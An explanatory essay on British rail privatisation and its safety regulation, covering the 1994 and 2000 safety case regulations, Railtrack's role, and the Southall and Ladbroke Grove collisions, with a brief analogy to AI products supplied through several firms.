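# How Britain rebuilt rail safety regulation after privatisation, and what it implies for AI

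## How the railway was divided and who answered for safety

Between 1994 and 1997, the government privatised British Rail, the state company that ran nearly all trains in Great Britain, by breaking it up and selling it. Parliament set out the new structure in the Railways Act 1993. More than a hundred companies replaced British Rail, most of them tied to each other by contract, and these separate firms had to settle safety questions that its managers had previously settled among themselves. Fatal accidents followed at Southall (1997), Ladbroke Grove (1999), Hatfield (2000) and Potters Bar (2002). Governments then rebuilt both the company that owned the track and the system of regulators. The state has since taken back the track and is now taking back passenger services.

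This case is relevant to AI because AI products also reach the public through several firms. One trains a general-purpose model, others host or adapt it, and another uses it with customers or staff. A fault may lie in how these pieces fit together, and each firm can then blame another. Few published works compare the two industries directly, so most of the comparison has to rest on matching the facts of each, and they do not always match. Britain's railways, for example, already had a state inspectorate more than 150 years old when the break-up began.

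### One railway, one rule book

The state had owned the railway since 1948 and ran it through a public corporation, the British Railways Board. The Board owned the track, signals, stations and trains. It employed the drivers, the signallers and the gangs who repaired the line, and wrote the rule book they all worked by. It also had its own police force and for many years built its own locomotives. If drivers complained that they could not see a signal properly, the complaint went up to a manager with authority over both the drivers and the signal.

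Having British Rail run the whole railway did not guarantee safety. In December 1988 a technician's wiring error at Clapham Junction, in south London, led to a collision that killed 35 people. But the technician, the supervisors and the train crews all worked for British Rail, so it was clear which organisation was responsible.

Political responsibility followed a similar line. In *Back to Government?*, Leyland (2005) describes the British constitutional model as a chain in which officials answer to ministers, ministers to Parliament, and Parliament to the voters. A nationalised railway fitted that model reasonably well on paper. But Leyland reports that many constitutional lawyers think the chain is weak in practice, and points out that no minister resigned over the failures of rail privatisation.

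### The break-up

Margaret Thatcher's governments sold British Rail's hotels, ferries and engineering works but did not sell the railway itself. John Major's government won the 1992 election on a manifesto that promised to end the state monopoly but was vague about how. British Rail's managers wanted the government to sell the company whole. John Redwood, a minister, argued for regional companies that would each run their own track and trains. The government chose the Treasury's plan, in which many passenger franchises would run over a shared network. Either of the rejected plans would have kept the track and most of the trains on it under one management.

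Sweden had already separated railway infrastructure from train services in 1988. A European directive of 1991 required member states to keep separate accounts for the two, but let them decide whether to create separate organisations. Britain went much further, also splitting the ownership of passenger trains from their operation and the ownership of track from its maintenance. A government white paper of July 1992 proposed a publicly owned infrastructure company, but Robert Horton, who became the company's first chairman, lobbied for a sale, and the government floated it on the stock exchange in May 1996.

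The new structure took effect on 1 April 1994. At first most of the new units stayed under the British Railways Board, which sold them over the next three years. These were the main ones:

| Kind of company | Number at the start | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Railtrack | 1 | Owned the track, signals, bridges and stations, and employed the signallers |
| Passenger train operators | 25 | Ran trains under franchise and employed the drivers |
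| Rolling stock leasing companies | 3 | Owned the passenger trains and leased them to the operators |
| Freight operators | 6 | Ran freight trains with their own locomotives and wagons |
| Infrastructure maintenance units | 7 | Maintained the railway in a given area, under contract to Railtrack |
| Track renewal units | 6 | Replaced worn-out track, also under contract to Railtrack |

That makes 48 of the hundred or so companies. The rest did supporting work such as heavy repairs, signalling design, research and telecommunications. A consortium led by Wisconsin Central, an American railway company, soon bought five of the six freight operators and merged them back together as English Welsh & Scottish Railway (EWS).

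A passenger travelling from Doncaster to London King's Cross in early 2000 depended on several companies. Great North Eastern Railway (GNER) held the franchise, employed the driver and ran Doncaster station on a lease from Railtrack. The locomotive and coaches belonged to Eversholt, a leasing company owned by the bank HSBC, and GNER serviced them between trips. Railtrack owned the rails, overhead wires and signals, and its signallers set the route. On the stretch through Hertfordshire, Railtrack paid Balfour Beatty, a construction group, to inspect and repair the rails and another contractor, Jarvis, to replace them when they wore out. The express probably overtook a freight train that EWS owned and drove. Railtrack leased out most of its 2,509 stations but managed King's Cross itself.

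GNER's passengers' lives depended on rails that Balfour Beatty maintained, but GNER had no contract with Balfour Beatty. Its contracts were with Eversholt, Railtrack and the public official who awarded franchises. If a GNER driver felt a bad jolt, the driver told a Railtrack signaller, and Railtrack was then responsible for sending the contractor. Railtrack was at the centre of the system. Each operator paid it for access to the network, and it passed on compensation from the companies that caused delays to those that suffered them.

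A critic in The Independent, writing after the public inquiry into Ladbroke Grove, saw two big flaws in the structure: the government had sold Railtrack as an ordinary profit-maximising company, and it had separated the track from the running of trains. In the critic's view, the old railway had run on a shared habit of coordination, while the new one was "held together by legal contracts". Leyland, who declares a personal interest as a commuter, is about as harsh, arguing that the scheme had no clear rationale and that the later accidents indicated that neglect was putting passengers at risk. Both judged the design after the accidents had happened, and shared habits can fail too, as they did at Clapham Junction. Statistics are needed to establish whether accidents became more frequent after 1994.

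### Duty holders and interfaces

British safety law places each safety duty on a particular company or person, called the duty holder. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made every employer a duty holder towards its staff and anyone else its work might endanger. The employer must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means it must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

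Before 1994 British Rail was the duty holder for almost everything that happened on its lines. Afterwards every company on the Doncaster train's route was a duty holder for its own work. These duties could overlap, because Railtrack kept its own duty when it hired a contractor. Both Railtrack and its contractor Balfour Beatty were therefore responsible for a cracked rail in Hertfordshire. Having two responsible companies gave more protection in law, but in practice each could believe that the other was dealing with the rail.

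Safety problems tend to arise at interfaces, the points where the work of two organisations meets and the safety of one depends on what the other does or says. Railways have always had physical joins, most obviously where wheel meets rail, and the 1993 Act turned many of them into boundaries between companies. For example, Railtrack decided where to put a signal and what else stood near it, the leasing company owned the cab from which the driver saw it, and the train operator taught the driver the route. If the driver misread the signal, all three might have contributed, but only Railtrack could move it, and Railtrack might not know that drivers found it confusing unless the operator told it.

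The government first responded to this problem with the safety case, a document in which a company argues, with evidence, that its operation is safe enough. Railtrack decided whether to accept the train operators' safety cases.

### The public bodies in 1994

Leyland notes that breaking up the industry also meant separate systems of regulation for the general running of the railway, the award of franchises, and safety.

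The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, regulated safety on the railway as well as in factories and on building sites. The Railway Inspectorate, a body of state inspectors founded in 1840, had moved to the HSE from the Department of Transport in 1990. Its inspectors approved new and altered works and investigated accidents.

A new official, the Rail Regulator, oversaw economic matters. The first was John Swift, a barrister. The Regulator issued and enforced operating licences, and contracts to use track or stations were invalid without the Regulator's approval, except at some exempt facilities. Every five years the Regulator reviewed what Railtrack could charge the train operators. The office had no responsibility for safety.

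The third body was the Director of Passenger Rail Franchising, who turned the 25 passenger units into franchises and sold them. In the first round, each franchise generally went to the bidder who would cost the taxpayer least.

These jobs were formally separate, but a worn-out length of track could involve all of them. The HSE could insist that Railtrack make it safe. Railtrack would pay for the work from the charges it collected from train companies, which the Rail Regulator set. The franchising director subsidised the train companies, and they used part of the subsidy to pay those charges. No one below ministers was responsible for the whole problem.

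The argument over how much responsibility a rail regulator should carry was much older than privatisation. After a fatal accident at Walton Junction in 1862, an inspector, Captain Henry Tyler, recommended improvements, but the railway company ignored them. Five years later a second accident at the unaltered junction killed eight people. Another inspector, William Yolland, wrote an angry report. He observed that the government could inquire into accidents but could not order a company to change anything, and that the only person facing any liability was a signalman of thirty years' service, who was about to stand trial for manslaughter. Yolland wanted the government to have powers of compulsion. Tyler did not, even though the company had ignored his own advice. He thought responsibility for passengers lay clearly with the companies, and that government orders would make that responsibility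 less clear.

Governments took Tyler's side until 1889, when a runaway excursion train at Armagh, in Ireland, killed 80 people on a Sunday school outing. Within two months Parliament gave the government power to require three measures that the inspectors had been urging for decades: automatic brakes along the whole train, signalling that kept trains a fixed section apart, and mechanical locking that prevented signals and points from being set in conflict. Yolland had complained about a single company that would not act, but after 1994 the inspectors had the harder problem that it could be unclear which company ought to act.

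### Red signals and the devices that guard them

Two of the accidents that exposed the faults of the new structure, at Southall, where seven people died, and Ladbroke Grove, where 31 died, began when a train passed a red signal without permission. This is called a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. The driver may have misread or missed the signal, or the train may have slid on wet leaves. Most SPADs do no harm, because engineers leave a safety margin beyond the signal and the train usually stops within it. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* gives a figure of more than 500 SPADs a year at the time of a joint inquiry into the subject, which reported in 2001, down from 771 at an earlier count. Rail was still by far the safest way to travel on land, according to Brightmine, and a few catastrophes accounted for much of the rise in deaths.

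Three devices matter to what happened. The oldest is the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which British Rail had been fitting since the 1950s. A magnet between the rails, a short distance before the signal, triggers a bell in the cab if the signal is green and a horn if it shows anything else. When the horn sounds, the driver has a couple of seconds to press a button before the brakes come on. After the driver presses it, a black and yellow disc in the cab serves as a reminder, but the driver has full control again and can carry on past a red light. AWS protects against a driver who has fallen asleep or is looking elsewhere. It is much weaker against one who presses the button out of habit, which is easy to do on a busy line because the horn is the same for yellow and red signals.

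Automatic Train Protection (ATP) can brake a train without the driver. Equipment on the track sends the train information about what the next signal shows and how far away it is. An onboard computer continuously calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. If the driver exceeds that speed, the computer gives a warning and then applies the brakes. The inquiry into the Clapham Junction collision had recommended ATP for the national network. British Rail tried it on two routes, but the national scheme lapsed because its cost looked excessive for the expected safety benefit.

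The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) was the cheaper substitute. It checks trains only at particular points. When a signal is red, a pair of transmitters beside it triggers the brakes of any train that passes over them. A second pair, further back on the approach, forms a speed trap. The first transmitter starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the time is up, it is going too fast and the brakes come on. The distance between the transmitters sets the speed limit. With a timer of about one second, transmitters 20 metres apart will catch any train going faster than about 20 metres a second, or 45 miles an hour. TPWS often lets the train pass the red signal, but is designed to stop it before it reaches anything it could hit. Above roughly 75 miles an hour, the standard layout cannot be relied on to do that.

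Sir David Davies, an engineer who had reviewed the question, therefore advised the government to install TPWS across the network as soon as possible and ATP on high-speed lines when they were upgraded. Hansard (2000) records that in March 2000 Lord Faulkner of Worcester asked ministers to confirm that they had accepted these recommendations.

All of these devices have one part on the track and another on the train. British Rail had bought both. After privatisation, Railtrack owned the magnets and transmitters on the track, and a leasing company owned the receivers on the train. The train operator had to keep the receivers working and decide, within the rules, whether a train could go out with a failed one.

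## How companies approved one another's safety plans, 1994 to 2000

In July 1992, the month of the white paper on rail privatisation, the Labour MP Nigel Spearing asked for an official report on the training and working rules of train crews before ministers changed how the railway ran. Roger Freeman, a transport minister, replied that the government was asking the Health and Safety Commission to study the safety implications of the whole plan (Hansard, 1992). This board supervised the HSE and proposed safety regulations to ministers.

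In early 1993 the Commission's report, *Ensuring Safety on Britain's Railways*, recommended that every company running trains should write a safety case, that Railtrack should examine and accept these documents, and that the HSE should accept Railtrack's own. People in the industry called this arrangement the cascade. Smith's doctoral thesis, *The UK Rail Industry 1993-2000* (2002), traces the safety case to the nuclear and oil industries and reports that industry experts made the decision to adapt it for railways, with little public debate. Offshore oil companies had only recently begun writing safety cases, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. AI developers have since adopted the term "safety case".

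In August 1993 the Commission's chairman, Sir John Cullen (not the judge Lord Cullen, who later led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry), warned potential rail contractors at a London seminar that the sale could bring in companies with little or no experience of running railways. Without adequate controls, he said, accidents would probably become more frequent and possibly more severe (Clement, 1993, *Rail sell-off 'could increase accidents'*). Outside operators therefore had to show that they could identify risks, set up clear lines of responsibility and co-operate with other companies.

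Ministers appear to have taken the Commission's advice. According to the preamble of *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, they put the Commission's proposals into law "without modifications". In April 1996 another transport minister, John Watts, told Parliament that the government had implemented the recommendations in full (Hansard, 1996). Watts was defending the government's own record, but the preamble supports his claim for these regulations. The safety regulator, rather than ministers, came up with the idea that Railtrack should judge its own customers.

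### What a safety case had to contain

The regulations came into force on 28 February 1994, a month before the break-up of British Rail. A train operator's safety case had to cover:

- the service it meant to run, the equipment it would use, and any technical specifications and procedures that affected safety
- its safety policy and objectives
- the main findings of its risk assessment
- its management system, including how it made sure that staff were competent and how it consulted them
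- how it would pass safety information to its own staff and to other operators
- how it would investigate accidents and take part in other operators' investigations
- how it would manage outside contractors working on its premises or equipment
- its procedures for emergencies and for designing and buying equipment
- how it would audit itself

Most of this list concerns management. A safety case covered the organisation that would maintain equipment such as brakes in much more detail than the equipment itself. The standard of proof also varied between items. An operator had to demonstrate that its management system, its staff's competence and its channels for passing on information were adequate, but it only had to describe its arrangements for managing contractors.

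A company that ran a station also had to include its plans for overcrowding and evacuation in its safety case. Railtrack had to explain in its own safety case how it would examine other companies' cases, what criteria it would use, and how it would make sure operators did what they had promised.

These duties fell on "railway operators", which the 1994 regulations defined as those who controlled the infrastructure or operated trains or stations. A company that only maintained track, or only leased out trains, did not have to write a safety case. Contractors had a legal duty to co-operate with the operators whose property they worked on. But the law treated Railtrack as in control of a stretch of line even while a contractor was working on it, so the safety case system covered the contractor's methods only through Railtrack's account of how it managed contractors.

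### How a new train company got approval

Suppose that in 1997 a company called Eastmoor Trains wants to start a service between Leeds and Norwich, using leased trains and newly hired drivers. Because the service is new, Eastmoor has to prepare a safety case from scratch. If it had taken over an existing service, it would have inherited the safety case that Railtrack had already accepted for that service's trains.

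An operator wrote its safety case in consultation with its employees' safety representatives and sent it to Railtrack. Railtrack had to tell the HSE at once that it had received the safety case. Railtrack's staff then examined it against the criteria in Railtrack's own safety case and recorded what they checked.

The word "accept" had two meanings in the regulations. When the HSE accepted Railtrack's safety case, it declared itself "satisfied with the case for health and safety made out in it". Railtrack applied a narrower test to Eastmoor's safety case. It looked only at the procedures that affected Railtrack's own legal duties, and asked whether, combined with everyone else's procedures, they would "be capable of ensuring compliance by [Railtrack] with those duties". Eastmoor's driver training mattered for this test because a badly trained driver might pass one of Railtrack's signals at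 red. Railtrack could accept the safety case without having a view on Eastmoor's precautions against burns in the buffet car, since these probably did not affect Railtrack's duties.

This narrower test also limited how much Eastmoor had to write. Apart from the station plans, a safety case needed only enough detail for the company or body accepting it to make a decision. If Railtrack had no interest in a subject, the document could be brief about it.

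If Railtrack is satisfied, it notifies Eastmoor, listing the procedures that bear on its own duties, and sends a copy of everything to the HSE. Eastmoor must promise in writing to comply with any reasonable request from Railtrack on matters affecting its safety duties. Eastmoor must also wait 28 days before running its first train, which gives the HSE's inspectors a chance to read their copy. The inspectors have general powers under the 1974 Act to stop dangerous work, but the service can begin without their approval.

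If Railtrack refuses, it must give reasons. Eastmoor then has 28 days to take its safety case to the Secretary of State, who must consider the Commission's advice and apply the same test as Railtrack. Railtrack cannot keep a company off the network by not answering, because an unreasonably long silence counts as a refusal.

Once the trains are running, Eastmoor commits a crime if it does not follow the procedures in its safety case. It has a defence if following them would have been less safe and it had no time to revise the document. It also has a defence if another company's failure to co-operate caused the breach and Eastmoor had taken every reasonable precaution. Before making a material change, such as running trains without guards, it must send Railtrack a revision. It must review the whole document at least every three years and send Railtrack a report of the review. It must also arrange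 audits by people independent enough to be objective, though they can be its own employees.

Companies already running trains, stations or infrastructure when the regulations came into force had two years to get a safety case accepted. Railtrack could not accept another company's safety case until the HSE had accepted Railtrack's own.

### Railway Group Standards

Railtrack's Safety and Standards Directorate examined the safety cases. Railtrack kept it separate from the managers who ran the lines and sold access to them. The directorate also wrote the Railway Group Standards, the network's common technical and operating rules. The "Railway Group" was Railtrack and the operators whose safety cases it had accepted.

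British Rail could set such rules by internal instruction. After 1994, many separate companies still needed wheels that fitted the same rails, brakes that stopped a train within the distances the signals allowed, and drivers and signallers who used the same words for the same things. Safety cases could not ensure this because each company wrote its own, whereas the standards applied to every company.

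The standards were binding mainly through contracts and licences. An operator's licence and its access agreement with Railtrack required it to comply with them, and Railtrack wrote the relevant ones into its contracts with maintenance firms. The standards affected leasing companies indirectly, since no operator would want to rent a train it could not legally run. A company that could not meet a standard had to ask the directorate for permission to depart from it.

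The directorate therefore wrote rules for Railtrack's customers and decided whether they could run trains, even though it was part of Railtrack, which had to obey the same rules. Its decisions could also move costs from one company to another. For example, to reduce the danger at an awkward signal, Railtrack could pay to move it or the operators could pay to give drivers more training. Even a scrupulous directorate would have struggled to convince the operators that it was impartial.

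### Why Railtrack did the vetting

There were good reasons to give Railtrack this job. It knew the network better than anyone else, its signallers controlled every train, and it was the only company with a contract with every operator. It could see how one company's plans would affect another's, which no operator could do from its own documents.

Railtrack was also legally responsible for the safety of its infrastructure. If an operator's bad practices could put Railtrack in breach of the law, it was reasonable to let Railtrack keep that operator off the line. Captain Tyler had used a similar argument against government orders in the 1860s.

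And the Railway Inspectorate was small. The cascade let the HSE concentrate on Railtrack's safety case and a limited number of station cases, such as those for the stations Railtrack ran itself. Otherwise it would have had to assess more than thirty large documents while carrying on with its inspections and accident investigations.

Railtrack had a conflict of interest because it earned its income by selling track access to the companies whose safety cases it vetted. Rejecting a safety case could mean losing a customer. Railtrack could also benefit from demanding precautions at the operator's expense, because these could save it from paying to alter the track.

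The 1994 regulations guarded against only one of these dangers. An operator that thought Railtrack had been too strict could appeal to the Secretary of State, but passengers or employees who thought it had been too lenient had no right of appeal. The HSE received a copy of each accepted safety case, so its inspectors could have spotted a bad one if they had time to read it closely, but the cascade was partly meant to save them that work.

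The system also risked letting paperwork replace inspection. A safety case might describe an excellent driver training programme, but somebody still had to visit the depot to check whether the drivers had completed it. The operator's own auditors or Railtrack could do that, though the regulations required Railtrack to follow up only on matters that affected its own duties. The HSE kept its power to inspect, but it depended on Railtrack for much of what it knew about how the companies worked together.

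Smith goes further and argues that the HSE and the Railway Inspectorate showed signs of being "captive" regulators because they relied too heavily on Railtrack. Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. Relying on a company for information is a different problem. It can arise even when the regulator is determined to be tough, and the cascade made it almost certain.

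### Who was left out of the argument

Smith's broader complaint is that safety cases took decisions about risk away from elected politicians and the public. In Smith's account, operators and regulators negotiated each safety case between themselves. They supported their decisions with quantified risk assessment, which estimates how often an accident will happen and how much harm it will do, then multiplies the two.

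In an invented example, analysts estimate that a collision at a certain junction will happen once in 200 years and kill ten people, an average of 0.05 deaths a year. A new signal layout would cost £2 million, last for 40 years and halve the risk, so it would prevent 0.025 deaths a year, or one death over its lifetime. The company can then compare £2 million per death prevented with the amount it normally spends to prevent a death. But nobody has watched the junction for long enough to know whether the collision is likely once in 200 years or once in 100, and if it is once in 100, the cost per death prevented falls to £1 million.

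The method is useful because it makes people state their guesses and lets a company compare one precaution with another. Smith objects that the industry presented the results as scientific findings that no rational person could dispute. Smith draws on the sociologists Brian Wynne and Alan Irwin, who argued that official science tends to hide its assumptions and uncertainties, and that technical language keeps the public out of the discussion. The thesis supports the objection with evidence from the Ladbroke Grove inquiries, where experts acting for different parties used the same methods and reached radically different conclusions.

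Smith's claim that everyone else was excluded is a little too strong. The Commission consulted on the draft regulations in 1993, and each operator had to consult its employees' safety representatives about its safety case. The claim holds up better for passengers, because the 1994 regulations gave them no right to see an accepted safety case or to comment on one before Railtrack accepted it.

Smith also doubts that safety cases suited a railway made up of so many companies. The thesis relies on the American sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where failures in different parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw (interactive complexity) and where a failure in one part spreads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in (tight coupling). Smith accepts that railways use fairly simple technology, but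 argues that the break-up added both features through organisation and contracts. Many subcontractors worked outside the safety case system. The economic regulators also set performance targets backed by heavy financial penalties, which in Smith's view pulled companies away from safety.

Smith based the thesis on official documents and on interviews, some confidential, with people in the industry. These are good evidence of how the system worked and how people inside it saw it, but weaker support for the conclusion that the safety case system had failed. Perrow himself wrote that "normal" refers to a property of the system, not to how often accidents happen, so the theory cannot show that there were more accidents after 1994. Smith nevertheless thought it unwise to extend safety cases further, and looked instead to punitive fines and prosecuting companies and individuals for corporate killing.

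### The HSE takes over

The government kept safety cases but took the final decision on them away from Railtrack. After the collisions at Southall and Ladbroke Grove, John Prescott, the Secretary of State responsible for transport, signed *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* on 2 October 2000. They came into force on 31 December and replaced the 1994 regulations.

| | 1994 regulations | 2000 regulations |
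|---|---|---|
| Who accepted a train operator's safety case | Railtrack | HSE |
| Railtrack's role | Made the decision | Examined the case and sent the HSE a recommendation |
| Outside assessment | None | A report by an independent assessment body |
| Audit | By the operator, which could use its own staff | Also a yearly audit by an independent assessment body |
| What the operator had to disclose about its risk assessment | Main findings | Main findings, methods of calculation and assumptions |
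| Public access | None | Anyone could inspect an accepted case, apart from personal, confidential or security information |
| HSE power to order a revision | None | Yes, with reasons |

The 2000 regulations required a company like Eastmoor to send its safety case to the HSE and Railtrack at the same time. Railtrack still examined how the plans would affect its own duties, so the HSE could draw on Railtrack's knowledge of the network. But the HSE could reject Railtrack's advice if it gave reasons, and if Railtrack was slow to respond, the HSE could give notice and decide without it. The HSE applied the broader test of whether it was satisfied with the case for health and safety as a whole. The regulations also dropped the rule that had limited how much detail an operator needed to include.

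Two of the changes bear on Smith's criticisms. Operators now had to set out the methods and assumptions behind their risk calculations, and members of the public could read the result. An outsider could find out that a figure rested on one collision in 200 years and ask why. But the public could see only the accepted version, so the earlier discussion stayed between the companies, the assessors and the HSE.

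Railtrack gained some duties when it lost the final say. It had to take all reasonable steps to ensure that operators followed the parts of their safety cases that affected its own responsibilities. If it knew that an operator was departing from its safety case in a way likely to increase the risk of serious injury, Railtrack had to tell the HSE within seven days, even if the operator had already corrected the problem. Railtrack also had to arrange the independent assessments and the yearly audits. It still chose the assessors, though they had to be independent of it. At about the same time, Railtrack moved the Safety and Standards Directorate into a separate subsidiary.

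The change reached existing operators gradually. The law treated safety cases that Railtrack had already accepted as if the HSE had accepted them. Most operators then had to submit a revision containing the newly required material at their next three-yearly review, and all had to do so by the end of 2002. The *rogs 2006 review*, an official assessment of the later regulations, explains that in 2006 the government replaced safety cases with a similar requirement for a safety management system.

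The definition of a railway operator stayed the same in 2000. A company that only maintained or renewed track still did not have to write a safety case, and a train operator still only had to describe how it managed its contractors.

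## Warnings that were not acted on: Southall and Ladbroke Grove

The 1994 safety case system was still in force when two fatal collisions happened on the main line into London Paddington. At Southall, on 19 September 1997, an express run by Great Western Trains passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing seven people and injuring 139. At Ladbroke Grove, on 5 October 1999, a local train run by Thames Trains passed a red signal and hit a Great Western express head-on, killing 31 people and injuring more than 400. Railtrack had accepted both companies' safety cases.

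John Uff, a barrister and engineer, led the public inquiry into Southall and reported in February 2000. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who had investigated the Piper Alpha fire, led the one into Ladbroke Grove. He published Part 1 of his report, on the collision and its causes, in June 2001 and Part 2, on safety management and regulation, in September. Both men found that people in the industry had known about the danger beforehand.

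### Southall: an express with its warning system cut out

The Southall express was the 10.32 from Swansea to Paddington, a diesel train with a power car at each end. A signaller had set a route for a freight train of empty wagons to cross the main line in front of it. Signals protected this routine move. An approaching driver would see a signal with two yellow lights, then one with a single yellow, then a red. Drivers need the two warnings because a train at 125 miles an hour takes more than a mile to stop. The express driver did not brake until he saw the red, when he was much too close to stop in time.

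The Automatic Warning System (AWS) should have sounded a horn in the driver's cab before each yellow signal and applied the brakes if he did not respond, but it was switched off.

The equipment had been faulty since the previous day. Great Western's depot at Old Oak Common, in west London, did not fix it overnight, and a driver later isolated the AWS, switching it off so that it could no longer hold the brakes on. This made no difference on the way to Swansea, because the faulty power car was at the back. The train then reversed for the return journey, as these trains normally do at a terminus, which put the power car without a working AWS at the front.

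The cab also had Automatic Train Protection (ATP), a more powerful system that can brake a train without the driver. British Rail had tried ATP on this route and one other. Uff found that it would have prevented the collision, but it was off too. Great Western let its trains run without ATP and had not kept all its drivers trained to use it. With both systems off, the passengers' safety depended entirely on the driver noticing the signals.

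Great Western had the best chances to stop this. It could have repaired the AWS overnight, or turned the whole train on the triangle of lines near Swansea so that the cab with a working AWS led. It could have put a second person in the cab, as British Rail had once done on its fastest trains, or cancelled the service. Each of these required a manager with authority over the train to learn of the fault and act on it. The driver who took over at Swansea knew that the AWS was isolated, but he could not rearrange the train himself.

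Railtrack also played a part, because it was responsible for the rule book. The rules required staff to take a train with isolated AWS out of service at the first suitable place, but only if this caused no delay or cancellation. On a busy railway there may be no such place until the end of the day. The rules also did not require signallers to treat the train differently. A signaller who knew that an approaching express had no working AWS could have held the freight train back for a few minutes with almost no disruption.

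Uff put the driver's failure to respond to the signals first among the causes. He also blamed Great Western's maintenance, its management of the ATP trial, and Railtrack's failure to make rules that would have prevented the train from running normally. Most of the failures at Southall therefore happened inside one company, Great Western, which employed the drivers, ran the depot and controlled the train. British Rail could have failed to pass on the same message in the same way.

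Criminal proceedings delayed the Southall inquiry's public hearings, and therefore its lessons, for two years. The hearings opened in September 1999, about a fortnight before the collision at Ladbroke Grove.

### The signal at Ladbroke Grove

Between 1989 and 1992 British Rail rebuilt the tracks outside Paddington so that trains could run in either direction on each of six lines, which let the station handle more trains. It also meant that drivers leaving Paddington had to find their own signal in a row of signals on an overhead gantry, while the line curved and the tracks merged ahead.

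SN109 was one of the signals on a gantry about two miles out, near Ladbroke Grove. Bridges and overhead electric wires interrupted a driver's view of it on the approach. The wires were added after British Rail's rebuilding, for the Heathrow Express, an airport service that opened in 1998. The signal's shape was also unusual, because its red light sat to one side, like the foot of a backwards L, and drivers were used to seeing the lights in a single column.

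Michael Hodder left Paddington with the Thames train just after eight in the morning. The sun was low behind him and shone on the face of the signals. Signal SN109 was red to hold his train while the express came in. His AWS horn sounded, and he pressed the button to cancel it. But the horn was the same for yellow and red, so he could not have learned from it that he had misread the signal. He kept accelerating. About half a minute later his train hit the express at a combined speed of 210 kilometres an hour (130 miles an hour), according to Railway Gazette. Both drivers and 29 passengers died. Several fires broke out and severely burned some of the survivors.

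Hodder could not explain what he had seen. *Ladbroke Grove account*, a post on a system safety mailing list, quotes Cullen, who rejected any idea that Hodder had knowingly passed a red signal and had "no difficulty in accepting" that Hodder believed he had a signal to proceed. Cullen thought it likely that the poor view of SN109 and the bright sunlight had misled him.

Eight other trains had passed SN109 at red between August 1993 and August 1998, before Hodder's became the ninth. *cullen 2 railtrack 0*, a commentary by the trade union law firm Thompsons Solicitors, puts the nine within "just over five years", but counting from August 1993 it was a little over six. Nine was far more than usual for one signal. The network had tens of thousands of signals, and trains passed several hundred at red each year (known as signals passed at danger, or SPADs), so the average signal would go for decades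 without a SPAD.

Simple arithmetic was enough to show that another SPAD was likely. Eight SPADs in five years is 1.6 a year, or 1.8 over the thirteen and a half months between late August 1998 and early October 1999. If they kept happening at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more in that period was about 83 per cent (1 − e^−1.8). Eight events are too few to fix the rate precisely, but any sensible estimate would have made another SPAD more likely than not. The inquiry commissioned a report on the risk from Ian Murphy, a mathematics lecturer at Glasgow University, who worked from past experience.

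The chance that a SPAD would kill anyone was much lower, since the overrunning train usually stopped in time or met no other train. This may partly explain why the record caused so little alarm. Each of the eight trains had avoided an accident, and it was easy to take this as a sign that the safety margin was working.

### What Railtrack did about it

Railtrack owned SN109 and held the record of its SPADs. The usual way to deal with a troublesome signal was to convene a signal sighting committee, a small group including engineers and people who knew the driver's job, to view the signal as a driver would. The committee could recommend moving the signal, changing its lights or clearing whatever was in the way. Cullen found that Railtrack had repeatedly failed to convene a committee for SN109, although its own procedures called for one and investigators of earlier incidents had recommended it.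 Railtrack had also failed to carry out a proper risk assessment of the signalling around Paddington.

Several working groups in and around Railtrack discussed SPADs near Paddington, but Cullen found their work disjointed and thought it had achieved little. Several groups could record the same problem in their minutes without anyone having to solve it.

In August 1998, after the eighth SPAD, the operations and safety director of the train operator Great Western, Alison Forster, also wrote to Railtrack to ask what it was going to do about SN109. She did not get a satisfactory answer. Great Western's drivers used the line every day, and fourteen months later the Thames train hit one of its expresses. But Great Western could not move the signal or order Railtrack to move it. It could write again, complain to the inspectorate, or stop running trains into Paddington, which would have ended its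 business.

Railtrack's senior managers saw the station very differently. In July 1998, a month before Forster's letter, its chief executive, Gerald Corbett, told a committee of MPs that the company regarded Paddington as "the best protected major terminal station" in the world. The Independent reports that Cullen found this statement "extraordinary" and that Corbett accepted it had been unfortunate. The claim had some basis, because Paddington was the terminus of a line with ATP. But ATP protected only trains fitted with it, and Thames Trains had decided in 1998 not to fit it.

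According to The Independent, Cullen accused Railtrack in his report of "institutional paralysis" and of "a lamentable failure" to respond to two earlier SPADs (signals passed at danger). His words describe a company that had the information it needed but failed to act on it.

### What the driver had learned

Hodder was new to the railway when Thames Trains recruited him in February 1999, and by the time of the crash he had been a qualified driver for about two weeks. British Rail had drawn most of its drivers from people who already worked on trains, so a new driver had often spent years watching other drivers read signals. A recruit from outside depended much more on the training course.

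Hodder's training course had two gaps. Thames Trains assessed his knowledge of the routes he would drive, but The Independent reports that the assessment did not cover the stretch between Paddington and Ladbroke Grove, one of the most complicated on the network. Nobody told him that SN109 was a "multi-SPAD" signal, the industry's term for one that several trains had passed at red. One of his trainers told the inquiry that he saw his job as teaching Hodder to drive the train, not teaching him the route. Someone else was supposed to do that, but Thames Trains had not made sure that anyone did.

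It is hard to say whether the warning would have saved him. A driver who knew about SN109 might have checked the signal again, or slowed down until he was certain. But most of the drivers who had previously passed it at red had much more experience than he did, and Cullen's main explanation was that the signal was hard to read, so better training would have reduced the risk but not removed it.

Safety cases were also meant to close this kind of gap, and Railtrack had accepted the one from Thames Trains. But the description of a training system can be acceptable even when the course itself leaves out two miles of track. Someone would have had to compare Hodder's assessment with a map to notice the omission.

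### The last half minute

The signallers who controlled the Paddington lines worked in a control centre at Slough, about 18 miles from the station. An alarm alerted them when a train ran past a red signal. They could then turn other signals to red and send a driver an emergency radio message to stop.

On 5 October the signaller on duty did not act at once. The signallers were used to drivers sliding a short way past a signal and then stopping on their own, so they usually waited to see whether this would happen. By the time it was clear the Thames train was not stopping, the signaller could only turn a signal to red in front of the express, which was already too close.

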